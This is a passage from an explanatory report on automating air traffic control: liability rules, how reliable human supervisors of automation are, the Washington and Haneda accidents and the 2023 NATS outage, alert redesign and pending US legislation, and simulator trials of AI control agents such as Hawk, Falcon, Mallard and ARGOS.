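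If a program sent clearances without a controller, American victims might find it harder to get compensation from the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers negligence by government employees, and no employee would have made the fatal decision. Claimants could blame the officials who chose the program, but the Act excludes many policy decisions. They could sue the manufacturer, but a contractor that followed precise government specifications and disclosed the known dangers may have a defence. Congress could solve this problem by making the government liable for the program's errors as if an employee had made them.

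Passengers on international flights can also claim under the Montreal Convention, which makes the airline liable for a death or injury up to roughly $200,000 per passenger, without proof of fault. The airline can avoid liability above that amount by proving that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. In the EU, a new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will have to prove a defect but not negligence, which should help when nobody can identify who made the mistake.

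### Airport decisions face fewer legal limits

An airport can let unlicensed software change a flight's stand because human stand planners don't need a licence either. Airports in the United States and Europe that handle airline traffic generally need a safety certificate, but the operator can largely decide how to assign stands, baggage belts and check-in desks. Its contracts with airlines often limit those decisions more than the certificate does. If the program assigns a wide aircraft to a narrow stand and a wingtip hits a building, the airport, the airline and their insurers can divide the cost under those contracts and ordinary negligence law.

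Annex 11 also lets a country assign traffic management on the apron, where aircraft park, to a tower or a separate unit. This makes it easier for an airport to try automation there without changing runway rules. But EASA's planned amendments cover airports and ground handling, so European operators may face more requirements for safety-related AI.

Some planning decisions are also subject to such rules. Part 65 covers aircraft dispatchers as well as tower controllers, so an American airline can't use a route-planning program in place of the certified dispatcher who shares responsibility for a flight plan. EU law requires a "natural or legal person" to coordinate take-off and landing slots at busy airports, so a company can do the job using whatever software it likes. A control centre, however, can't hold a controller's licence on behalf of its staff.

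## Is a supervising human a reliable safeguard?

Most of the tools described so far leave a dispatcher, a manager or a controller free to refuse their output, so they depend on that person to watch the program and catch its rare mistakes. A controller's licence doesn't show that its holder can do this, only that they can separate traffic themselves.

Suppose a controller working alone misses 1 conflict in 100, and a program misses 1 in 1,000. If the controller checks the program as carefully as they would work alone, and the two miss conflicts independently, together they miss only 1 in 100,000. But if supervising makes the controller less alert, so that they overlook one in four of the program's misses, the pair misses 1 in 4,000. That is 25 times as many as with careful checking, but still one-fortieth of what the controller would miss alone. If the program instead missed 1 in 10, the pair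 would miss 1 in 40, more than the controller would miss alone.

These figures are invented, but they show why it matters how much worse people get at a task that a machine usually does for them.

### When the aid misses a conflict

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a conflict detection aid in a simulation. The controllers detected conflicts better with the aid while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had no aid.

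In a similar experiment, the psychologist Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people on a simple simulator with four levels of automation (General Aviation News, 2009). The people with more automation were worse at detecting collisions after the automation failed. Sethumadhavan attributed this to highly automated systems leaving controllers out of the decisions, which makes it hard for them to take back control.

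Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent measurement in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They had 204 students manage simulated traffic for 90 minutes. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself, moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

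Students with the stronger automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed. Two airliners flying head-on would get about 3.2 miles closer in that time. The effect size was moderate (d = 0.46), meaning a randomly chosen student from the strongly automated group would be slower than one from the other group about 63% of the time. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they eventually resolved, and students with the stronger automation raised fewer false alarms.

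Real controllers might do better or worse than the students. They have far more training, but the software in this experiment failed every 15 minutes on average. A controller supervising a good program might wait months for a failure, and would have much less reason to expect one.

Long periods of watching make this worse. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review, describes a job that involves little physical activity and demands constant attention, in shifts that regularly exceed six hours. That combination reliably makes people worse at detecting problems. The review also lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks.

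Automation can also fail by giving false reassurance. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) tested 20 professional controllers in a 24-minute simulation and analysed data from 17. The controllers used advanced tools for eight minutes, then ordinary equipment for eight, and then the advanced tools again, this time with faults. In some cases, the screen indicated that the software was resolving a conflict when it was doing nothing.

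The researchers found that a measure based on brain activity correlated with the controllers' performance, but the experiment is a weak test of how people cope with faulty tools. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so fatigue could partly explain any decline. The performance score is also odd because it divides an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer. A controller whom the expert rated 4 would score twice as high by rating their own work 2 instead of 4.

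### Too much trust and too little

Supervisors stop checking a tool they trust too much and ignore warnings from one they trust too little. Ideally, trust would match the tool's reliability, but the evidence on how trust affects performance is inconsistent. In an earlier study by the Griffiths team, people responded to failures more slowly after their trust rose. In the 2025 study, as participants' trust rose, they resolved more of the conflicts the software missed. The researchers suggest that these participants may have learned to predict when the software would fail, in which case higher trust reflected better knowledge of it.

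The result for workload was clearer in 2025. The odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale. This is a problem for relying on human backup, because a failure often creates extra work just when the supervisor has to take over.

Controllers learn from experience to distrust their tools. In interviews for *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a British controller recalled a tool that was wrong about at least half of the conflicts it predicted, so users had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Weeding out alerts is a sensible response to an unreliable tool, but the controller then has to assess the traffic and the tool at once, and may dismiss a real alert.

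### Washington: 26 seconds of warning

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, published its findings a year later. As at Überlingen, one controller was doing two jobs, in this case handling both the aeroplanes and the helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the work.

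The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) and its chairwoman's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet; they report it in sight and get approval to keep clear of it visually |
| About 90 | The controller now has 12 aircraft on frequency |
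| 26 | Conflict alert sounds and flashes in the tower |
| About 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells them to pass behind it, but a crew member's microphone blocks most of the message |
| After the blocked message | The crew again report an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter |
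| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart when the alert started, according to the NTSB (2026). The controller responded about 6 seconds later, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. This was fairly quick compared with a study Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events.

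The controller responded with a question, but under the controllers' manual should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and, if feasible, ordered a turn, climb or descent. The NTSB concluded that a standard warning to either crew could have prevented the collision. It suggested that the controller, who had little time and was handling other traffic, asked the question because it took less mental effort. In the last two minutes, the controller and the crews exchanged 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds.

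The controller also had reason to expect the helicopter to stay clear, because its crew had said they could see the jet and the same arrangement had worked many times before. The alert got the controller's attention, but it couldn't correct that expectation or select a better response.

Two other people in the tower were supposed to help. The assistant controller was writing down helicopter movements when she heard the alert. The supervisor, who had worked for more than four hours, did not recall the alert. Extra supervisors add less protection if they are all busy or tired, or all expect the same outcome.

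The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to a helicopter route that ran too close to a landing path, the FAA's failure to act on known risks, and its reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. A better alert might still have prevented the accident, but the controller would not have needed one if the route had been better designed.

### Do nuisance alerts weaken the response?

Alerts were common at Reagan National. Investigators identified five separate alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision. All of them looked and sounded the same, regardless of how dangerous the situation was. The NTSB estimates that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts and warns that such high rates may desensitise controllers.

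This is much higher than the 44% and 62% that Allendoerfer and colleagues found, although the NTSB used data from the same research. The difference seems to come from what counts as a nuisance alert. Near airports, controllers took no action on 44% of alerts, and in 67% of the remaining cases they had acted before the alert. Counting both groups as nuisances gives 44 + 0.67 × 56 = 81.5%. The same calculation for en route traffic gives 62 + 0.67 × 38 = 87.5%.

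Almost half of the "nuisance" alerts near airports came after a controller had already started dealing with the problem. These alerts still interrupt people, but they are also evidence that controllers often detect conflicts before the software does.

Desensitisation is a plausible but incomplete explanation, since the American and West African field studies had conflicting results. At Washington, the controller did respond, and part of the six-second delay came from another radio exchange. The uniform warning may have done more harm there than the number of false warnings, because it gave no sign that this alert was more serious than the previous four.

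### Haneda: a warning nobody acted on

On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landed at Tokyo's Haneda airport and struck a Coast Guard aircraft that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it.

The controller had told the Coast Guard crew to taxi to a holding point and said they were "number one", meaning first in line for departure. The captain believed he had permission to enter the runway. His aircraft stood there for about 40 seconds while the airliner approached.

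According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's interim report of December 2024, the tower's runway monitoring system worked as designed. It changed the colours of the runway and the aircraft on a screen to show that the runway was occupied. The controller didn't notice, and the system had no audible alarm. Controllers had no duty to watch the screen continuously, since their main job was to look outside and talk to pilots.

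At Washington, the controller noticed the alert but responded inadequately, whereas at Haneda the controller never noticed the warning. An alarm would have been more likely to get the controller's attention there. A direct signal to the airliner's crew, like the runway status lights at some American airports, wouldn't have depended on the controller.

Within days of the accident, Japan's transport ministry assigned an extra controller at Haneda to watch the screen. This was a reasonable emergency measure but would be a poor permanent one, because incursions are rare and people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods.

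### One flight plan and two identical failures

The failure in Britain on 28 August 2023 put nobody in immediate danger, but it shows what happens when people have to take over from a program at short notice. It began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that included two waypoints coded DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France.

NATS received the plan in two forms. One was the airline's original route, and the other was a more detailed list of points produced by EUROCONTROL. The program at NATS had to extract the British part of the flight:

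1. It found the points where the flight would enter and leave British airspace in the detailed list.
2. It looked for the exit point in the original route, but the airline hadn't listed it. This is normal, because a plan can name an airway without naming every point on it.
3. It therefore looked for the next point after the exit, which was DVL at Deauville.
4. It found the wrong DVL, at Devils Lake, near the start of the route.

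The flight seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The program couldn't process this and shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup then processed the same plan with the same software and also shut down, so both had failed within 20 seconds.

This kind of backup protects against a broken computer but not a mistake in the program. A person would probably have noticed that a flight can't leave Britain over North Dakota. The program would also have done far less damage if it had set aside the one plan it couldn't process and continued with the rest.

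Controllers still had radar and radio, and stored flight data covered the next four hours. After that, staff would have to enter plans by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with several hundred for the program. If 300 flights an hour needed plans, 240 an hour would be delayed or cancelled, or 960 after four hours of manual entry. NATS therefore restricted traffic before the stored data ran out.

Human support for the computer system was slow too. An engineer at home couldn't restart the system remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer for help, and normal processing resumed after about six hours. Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights that day and several hundred more afterwards. The independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority found that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers.

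The fallback kept aircraft safe only because NATS could hold most of the traffic on the ground and controllers had hours to prepare. If a program that separates aircraft in flight failed, controllers would have neither advantage.

### What controllers catch

Accident reports give a biased picture of human supervisors, because investigators rarely write about conflicts that controllers resolved in time. Homendy cites an FAA study that observed work at two control centres and counted threats such as blocked transmissions and wrong readbacks. On average, 15% of threats led to a controller's error, and 13% of errors led to an undesired state (a reduced margin of safety). At those rates, about 20 of every 1,000 threats would reduce the margin.

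Controllers may not have caught all of the other 980, since some threats would have come to nothing anyway and pilots or colleagues will have corrected some errors. Still, the system copes with most daily irregularities, and much of that work involves things a conflict detection program doesn't do, such as hearing doubt in a pilot's voice or asking a crew to repeat an altitude.

People can also handle situations that nobody designed for. On 11 September 2001, the FAA ordered all aircraft over the United States to land as soon as possible. No one had ever given such an order before, so a program trained on ordinary traffic would have had no examples to learn from. Controllers found airports for about 4,500 aircraft, many of them far from their destinations. The commission that investigated the attacks reported that the aircraft landed without incident.

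But those controllers separated traffic themselves every day. It would be risky to assume that people who had mainly supervised a program for ten years could do the same.

### Keeping the skill to take over

Suppose a controller resolves 20 conflicts a shift and works 180 shifts a year, or 3,600 conflicts a year. If a program takes over 95% of them, the controller resolves only 180. Those will probably be the unusual ones, so the controller will face harder problems with less practice. New controllers would be even worse off, since they would never have built up the skill.

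There is little direct evidence of how fast controllers' skills fade, and the closest comes from pilots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced. They could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same applies to controllers, they might remember how to phrase a clearance but lose some of their ability to plan traffic ahead.

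*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting controllers' expertise and training them in the strengths and limitations of AI tools. A centre could do this with regular simulator sessions, including some in which the tool fails without warning. Controllers could also work real traffic by hand in quiet periods to preserve basic skills, but this can't replace the simulator because it prepares them poorly for a failure at the busiest hour.

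The NTSB also wants American controllers to train every year in recognising threats and errors, using realistic scenarios. It had made a related recommendation in 2016, after two mid-air collisions, and closed it in 2023 because it considered the FAA's response unacceptable. None of the controllers it interviewed after the Washington collision knew the term "threat and error management".

### Planning for the failure

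Even skilled controllers can handle fewer aircraft without their tools. Suppose a sector accepts 60 flights an hour with a tool and 40 without it, and each flight spends 12 minutes there. The sector then normally contains 12 aircraft (60 × 12/60), but controllers can manage only 8 by hand. If the tool fails, they have to refuse new flights for about 4 minutes while 4 aircraft leave. Controllers in neighbouring sectors, who may have lost the same tool, must hold or reroute the flights that were about to enter.

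Stopping departures doesn't solve the immediate problem, because many of the next hour's flights are already in the air. If all 60 are airborne, that is 20 more than the sector's controllers can handle by hand. A planned degraded mode would specify in advance where those 20 go, who can order the restriction and which functions keep working. It would also limit normal traffic to a level from which the centre can recover. This would sacrifice some of the capacity that justified buying the tool, so the limit probably needs to be a rule rather than a decision made each busy day.

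A good degraded mode would reduce automation in steps. For example, a program that could no longer resolve conflicts might still detect them, as long as the fault hadn't affected its data. The system should also show the controller which functions have stopped, because misleading labels like those in the experiment by Borghini and colleagues would be more dangerous than a blank screen.

### Making alerts easier to act on

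After the Washington collision, the NTSB asked the FAA for "more salient and meaningful alerts to controllers based on the severity of the conflict" and for controller training on the new alerts. AVweb's *Changes Needed In Systems And Training* reported an earlier NTSB request to redesign conflict alert and reduce false alarms.

Suppose 15 of every 100 alerts tell the controller something useful. If the software marks 20 alerts as severe and 12 of them are useful, controllers would have a much better reason to act at once on a severe alert, since 60% would be useful. But only 3 of the other 80 would be useful, and controllers might soon ignore that group. Whether the design works therefore depends on how many dangerous conflicts the software puts in the lower category.

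Conflict alert uses three methods to detect a problem. One projects a straight path, another looks for manoeuvres and the third checks how close the aircraft already are. An FAA manager told investigators that available software improvements could use a different colour or sound for each method. This may help, but it would not rank alerts by severity, because any of the methods could detect a minor conflict or an imminent collision.

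Software could also direct attention more selectively. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) studied 24 novices to test whether eye movements can reveal workload and the reasons for errors. A future system might sound an alarm only if the controller hadn't looked at either of the aircraft in a conflict. Such a system might have helped at Haneda, where the controller missed the warning. At Washington, it could have made matters worse by staying silent, because a controller can look at both aircraft without understanding the danger.

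Another option is to warn the pilots as well. The NTSB simulated the Washington accident with ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and can warn the crew about nearby traffic. The jet's crew would have received the first warning 59 seconds before the collision, more than twice as early as the controller's alert. The warning wouldn't have depended on one busy controller or on a clear radio frequency.

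### What Congress may require

The House of Representatives responded to the collision with H.R. 7613, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB objected that the bill fell short of the board's recommendations. The amended text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), states that it responds to all 50. It includes training in managing threats and errors and limits on how long supervisors can work without relief.

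Section 116 would create a task force to plan improvements to conflict alert. Its members would include representatives of controllers, supervisors and FAA safety inspectors, along with experts in how people respond to alerts. They would have to consider nuisance alerts and available technology that the FAA isn't using.

The bill allows a lot of time for this:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| FAA convenes the task force | 3 months after the bill becomes law |
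| Task force works | 1 year, with a possible 6-month extension |
| Task force reports | 4 months |
| FAA completes its plan | 8 months |
| FAA carries out the plan | Up to 2 years |

If the bill became law in January 2027 and every step took the full time, controllers might not have all the improvements until April 2031, or October 2031 with the extension. Conflict alert is safety equipment, so careful testing is justified, but a simple change, such as a distinct sound for the most urgent alerts, shouldn't take four years.

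The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. In July, the NTSB was still urging Congress to reconcile them (Ryan 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On 7 December, negotiators announced an agreement that combines parts of both under the ROTOR name (Walsh 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The agreement would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to broadcast their position. Both chambers still have to approve it, probably in a larger year-end package, and the president has to sign it.

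The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), emphasises ADS-B In, military flights and helicopter routes. It isn't clear whether the negotiated bill still includes the conflict alert task force. The FAA doesn't need a new law to improve the alerts, since the NTSB addressed its recommendation directly to the agency. The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, which runs to January 2026, lists closed helicopter routes, restrictions on visual separation and more controller hiring, but no change to conflict alert.

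## How well do AI agents control traffic in trials?

The better a program controls traffic, the fewer mistakes its supervisor has to catch. No control centre is known to let an AI program choose clearances for airliners, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators. Researchers call such a program an agent because it observes the traffic and chooses what to do next, even if a person must approve the choice.

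### How a learning agent is set up

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a description of the traffic (the state), gives an instruction, and gets a numerical reward or penalty. Over millions of attempts, it learns to favour the instructions that bring the most reward.

*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent in full. The agent belongs to Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It controls two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet in an invented sector about 120 miles across. Every six seconds it receives ten numbers. Four for each aircraft give the turns needed towards its next two route points, its distance from the middle of the route and the time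 since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The agent can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, so it has five choices.

The reward consists mostly of penalties. At each step, an aircraft *d* miles from the middle of its route costs the agent

1 − e^(−(d/6)²)

points, which is 0.22 at 3 miles and 0.63 at 6. The agent also loses points for giving instructions less than a minute apart and for leaving the two aircraft on courses that will bring them close together. At the end of a run it earns a bonus for leaving the sector correctly, staying inside the boundaries and giving fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

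The penalty for closeness rises gradually, with no jump at the 5-mile minimum. When the aircraft are 30 miles apart, the agent loses about 0.59 points a step if their courses would bring them within exactly 5 miles of each other, and 0.84 if they would come within 4 miles. The agent therefore weighs separation against staying on route, whereas a controller has to treat the minimum as a rule. A larger penalty would make breaches rarer, but it might also teach the agent to send aircraft on long detours.

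The agent practised navigation for 2 million steps and then trained with the closeness penalty for 30 million more, equivalent to nearly six years of traffic. This took about 60 hours on a modern server. In 100 test runs of half an hour each, it let aircraft come within 5 miles of each other once. After similar training, a comparison agent with 37 choices, including turns of up to 90 degrees at a time, let this happen nine times. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But the researchers compared only one trained agent of each kind, and training them again might give a different result.

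The better agent still gave 81 instructions per run, or one every 22 seconds for two aircraft. That exceeds the researchers' limit and is far more than crews or a busy radio frequency could handle. The total was this high even though the software merged repeated small turns into a single instruction such as "turn right 70 degrees". A similar agent that only had to navigate gave about seven. The test also left out changes of height, a third aircraft, radio calls, storms, emergencies and neighbouring controllers.

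Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier studies for similar simplifications, such as letting the agent change only speed. Newer studies simplify in other ways. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) trains agents where two routes cross in a circle with a 30-mile radius. The simulated aircraft can hover, which airliners can't do. If two come too close, the simulator penalises the agent and removes both aircraft, whereas a real controller would still have to separate them.

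Taxiing is probably a better place to start, because aircraft on the ground can stop. In *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on a simulation of Changsha airport in China. At several traffic densities, the agent balanced safety and efficiency better than the planning, optimisation and learning methods they compared it with.

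### Agents that follow rules, search or write

A learning agent does most of its computing in training and can then respond almost instantly. Other agents do more of it while the aircraft are flying. Bluebird's Falcon is an optimiser that represents each flight as a series of points and heights, varies them repeatedly, and keeps the safest and most efficient versions. Its Hawk agent follows a decision tree that developers wrote after interviewing controllers. People can read Hawk's rules, but the agent can't respond to situations they don't cover.

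Search agents try out possible plans before acting. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe one called Mallard:

1. It makes an efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector and every one due within 15 minutes.
2. It simulates the next hour with different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact.
3. If two aircraft come too close, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both into parallel lanes.
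4. It simulates the whole sector again, in case the solution has created another conflict, and backs up to try something else if it has.

Mallard needs airspace with fixed lanes, because the number of possible plans would grow too fast if it could turn aircraft in any direction. The two outer lanes lie 3.5 miles either side of each route's centreline, which keeps aircraft in them 7 miles apart. Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with controllers and early tests in simplified scenarios. Mallard's design deals with lost radio contact more thoroughly than the learning agent's does, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in dense traffic.

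Language models produce the text of a controller's next message. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in multi-turn conversations. The best setup scored 0.31 out of 1 for similarity to what a human controller had said. The measure, ROUGE-L, counts words that appear in both messages in the same order, so it can be misleading. If the controller said "climb flight level three one zero" and the model wrote "descend flight level three one zero", five of the six words would match and the score would be 0.83. A different but safe clearance could score close to zero.

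Eight of the nine models sounded more like controllers when given a sample transcript, but automated judges didn't rate their messages any higher. Performance recovered when the researchers supplied the real conversation so far, which suggests that the models had been building on their own earlier mistakes. The paper recommends keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages or support training.

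These results apply to models that researchers had prompted but not retrained. A language model could also rank solutions from a conventional conflict solver, which would still check that each one was safe. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) mentions such systems, and itself retrains language models to keep small drones apart in simulation. It lists invented facts, slow answers and sensitivity to prompt wording as recurring problems in earlier work. Slow answers matter less if the model is ranking options for a conflict ten minutes away.

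### Hawk and Falcon take the trainees' exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave the agents Hawk and Falcon a version of the simulator exam from NATS's five-month basic course for new controllers. They used an exam because counting losses of separation doesn't show whether an agent controls traffic well. The agents' developers could use about 30 practice exercises. In the exam, each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that NATS had held back. Instructors observed and wrote reports, which a certified assessor used to give the final grades. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every area.

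| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor noted no loss of separation by either agent. Both still failed on safety because the college expects trainees to *ensure* separation, meaning that aircraft must stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. For Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

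Suppose a pilot at 28,000 feet asks to climb to 33,000, and in three minutes the aircraft will cross the path of another at 31,000. At 2,000 feet a minute, it will be safely above the other aircraft by then, but at 1,000 feet a minute it will be at exactly 31,000 feet. A well-taught trainee controller would clear it to 30,000 feet and let it continue once the two had passed. An agent that relies on its forecast might approve the whole climb at once, and usually nothing would go wrong.

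Errors of that size are common. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the standard performance model had an average error of 1,009 feet a minute in the rate of descent. A model trained on local flights reduced the error to 566 feet a minute, which is still large enough to matter.

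The grades seem fairly reliable. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they were about as consistent on agents as on people. Hawk's developers used the first reports to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. If the second exam used the same three exercises, some of its improvement may be specific to those exercises.

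In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, gave another reason for the first failures. The developers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam, and Cannon blamed processing power rather than the agent's method. Faster code may well improve that agent's planning. But Hawk failed on safety again after its planning had become satisfactory, so better planning alone may not be enough.

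The exam left out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes. The agents sent instructions straight into the simulator, so no pilot could mishear them. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, and the exam had no bad weather, which NATS began adding only later. The course is only the start of a controller's training, so even a full pass would not show that an agent was ready for live traffic, only for harder lessons.

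Working controllers have found other faults. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports early findings from sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon and commented aloud. In one case Hawk treated an aircraft as a problem because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, though at that speed it would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading long after a competent controller would have let it return to its route. Neither decision was dangerous, but the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and trusted them less as a result.

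### From recorded traffic to live traffic

The exam ran in an invented sector, but Bluebird's simulator also contains a digital twin of the 32 sectors that the London Area Control Centre manages. It draws on more than 20 million flights since 2016. Agents can issue eleven kinds of clearance, including headings, heights, speeds and changes of frequency, which a simulated pilot carries out after a realistic delay. The agent receives only the wind forecast, not the wind that moves the aircraft.

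Karp and Iannotta report in *Aerospace America* that in one trial using recorded traffic, an agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled flights in the sector above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but we can't tell from that how many conflicts the agent faced or how it resolved them.

The project planned a harder test for 2026, using live data. Controllers would handle the real aircraft as usual, while the agent gave instructions to digital copies of them. Data could flow only out of the control room, so the agent could not affect a flight. Researchers would compare the agent's decisions with the controllers'.

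This plan solves a problem with ordinary shadow mode, where nobody acts on the software's advice. If the software would turn an aircraft left and the controller leaves it alone, the real flight can't show whether the turn would have worked or caused another conflict. A digital twin can simulate the turn, but it soon becomes less realistic in other ways. Simulated aircraft outside the agent's sector normally repeat what the real ones do. If the agent delivers a flight to the next sector two minutes late, the real controller there won't react, because the real flight arrived on time. Real pilots also can't refuse the agent's instructions, because they never receive them.

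As of early December 2026, the partners don't appear to have published a result from the live trial. In January, Pepper and colleagues described a live data feed, but *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed live shadowing as a planned capability. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two engineering awards for Bluebird but no live trial. A teaching case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a learning agent has passed the trainees' exam and advises a controller on live traffic. The agent it is based on is still in simulation.

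Bluebird's simulator has been put to practical use, but its agents have not yet. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the simulator to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Other AI tools already in use, such as SMART, plan traffic flows but don't give clearances.

### Maastricht's plan to split the traffic

EUROCONTROL's centre at Maastricht controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Its automation project, ARGOS, is meant to find conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones to the controller, and carry them out by itself in some conditions. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of such conditions.

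Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, describes two ways to move towards full automation. A centre could automate more and more of every controller's work, but controllers would then go through a stage of mostly monitoring a machine's decisions. Maastricht chose instead to fully automate the control of simple traffic first and then extend this to harder cases. Controllers would still handle the complex flights, which would give them the practice that people who mostly monitor tend to lose.

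To allow for uncertainty in its forecasts, ARGOS requires 5 miles between aircraft now, 6 miles in a forecast one minute ahead and 8 miles in a forecast eight minutes ahead. For aircraft crossing at right angles, a 10-knot error in the wind forecast would by itself justify only about 5.9 miles at eight minutes, so the rule leaves room for other errors. The plan also includes checks on whether crews comply. After sending a climb clearance by data link, the system would compare it with the height selected on the autopilot. This would catch a wrong setting before the aircraft reached the wrong level, which Bluebird's exam didn't test.

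Dividing flights between a machine and a person is difficult because the flights share the same airspace. Suppose the machine controls eight of the twelve aircraft in a sector and the person controls the other four. Of the 66 pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict, the machine controls both aircraft in 28, the person controls both in 6, and each controls one in the remaining 32, nearly half. When one of those 32 pairs conflicts, somebody has to decide which aircraft gives way, and the person may know little about the flight the machine has been handling.

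*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (2024) tested this arrangement in a simulation with six Maastricht controllers. The software suggested which flights to hand to a "digital colleague", but the controllers made the final decision. They found the arrangement acceptable after some experience with it, though almost all of them departed from the suggested split. The study attributes this partly to the automation's limited abilities and partly to suggestions that ignored how flights affected each other. Six people are too few to measure an effect on safety, but the result suggests that a fixed division into simple and complex flights would be hard to maintain.

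In their exam study, Carvell and colleagues report that ARGOS was not in operation in January 2026, but they considered it the closest any system had come to automating controllers' decisions. They add that it relies on hand-written methods rather than recent AI. A EUROCONTROL (2023) slide lists the use of ARGOS in a shadow system to help aircraft avoid leaving contrails, the ice clouds that form behind them, but this listing is not evidence of how well it worked.

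### Do controllers accept advice that suits them?

An agent that only advises can also fail if controllers reject its good advice. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* distinguishes this role from one in which the agent controls the sector and a person intervenes. In either role, controllers need a way to judge whether the agent's proposals are sensible.

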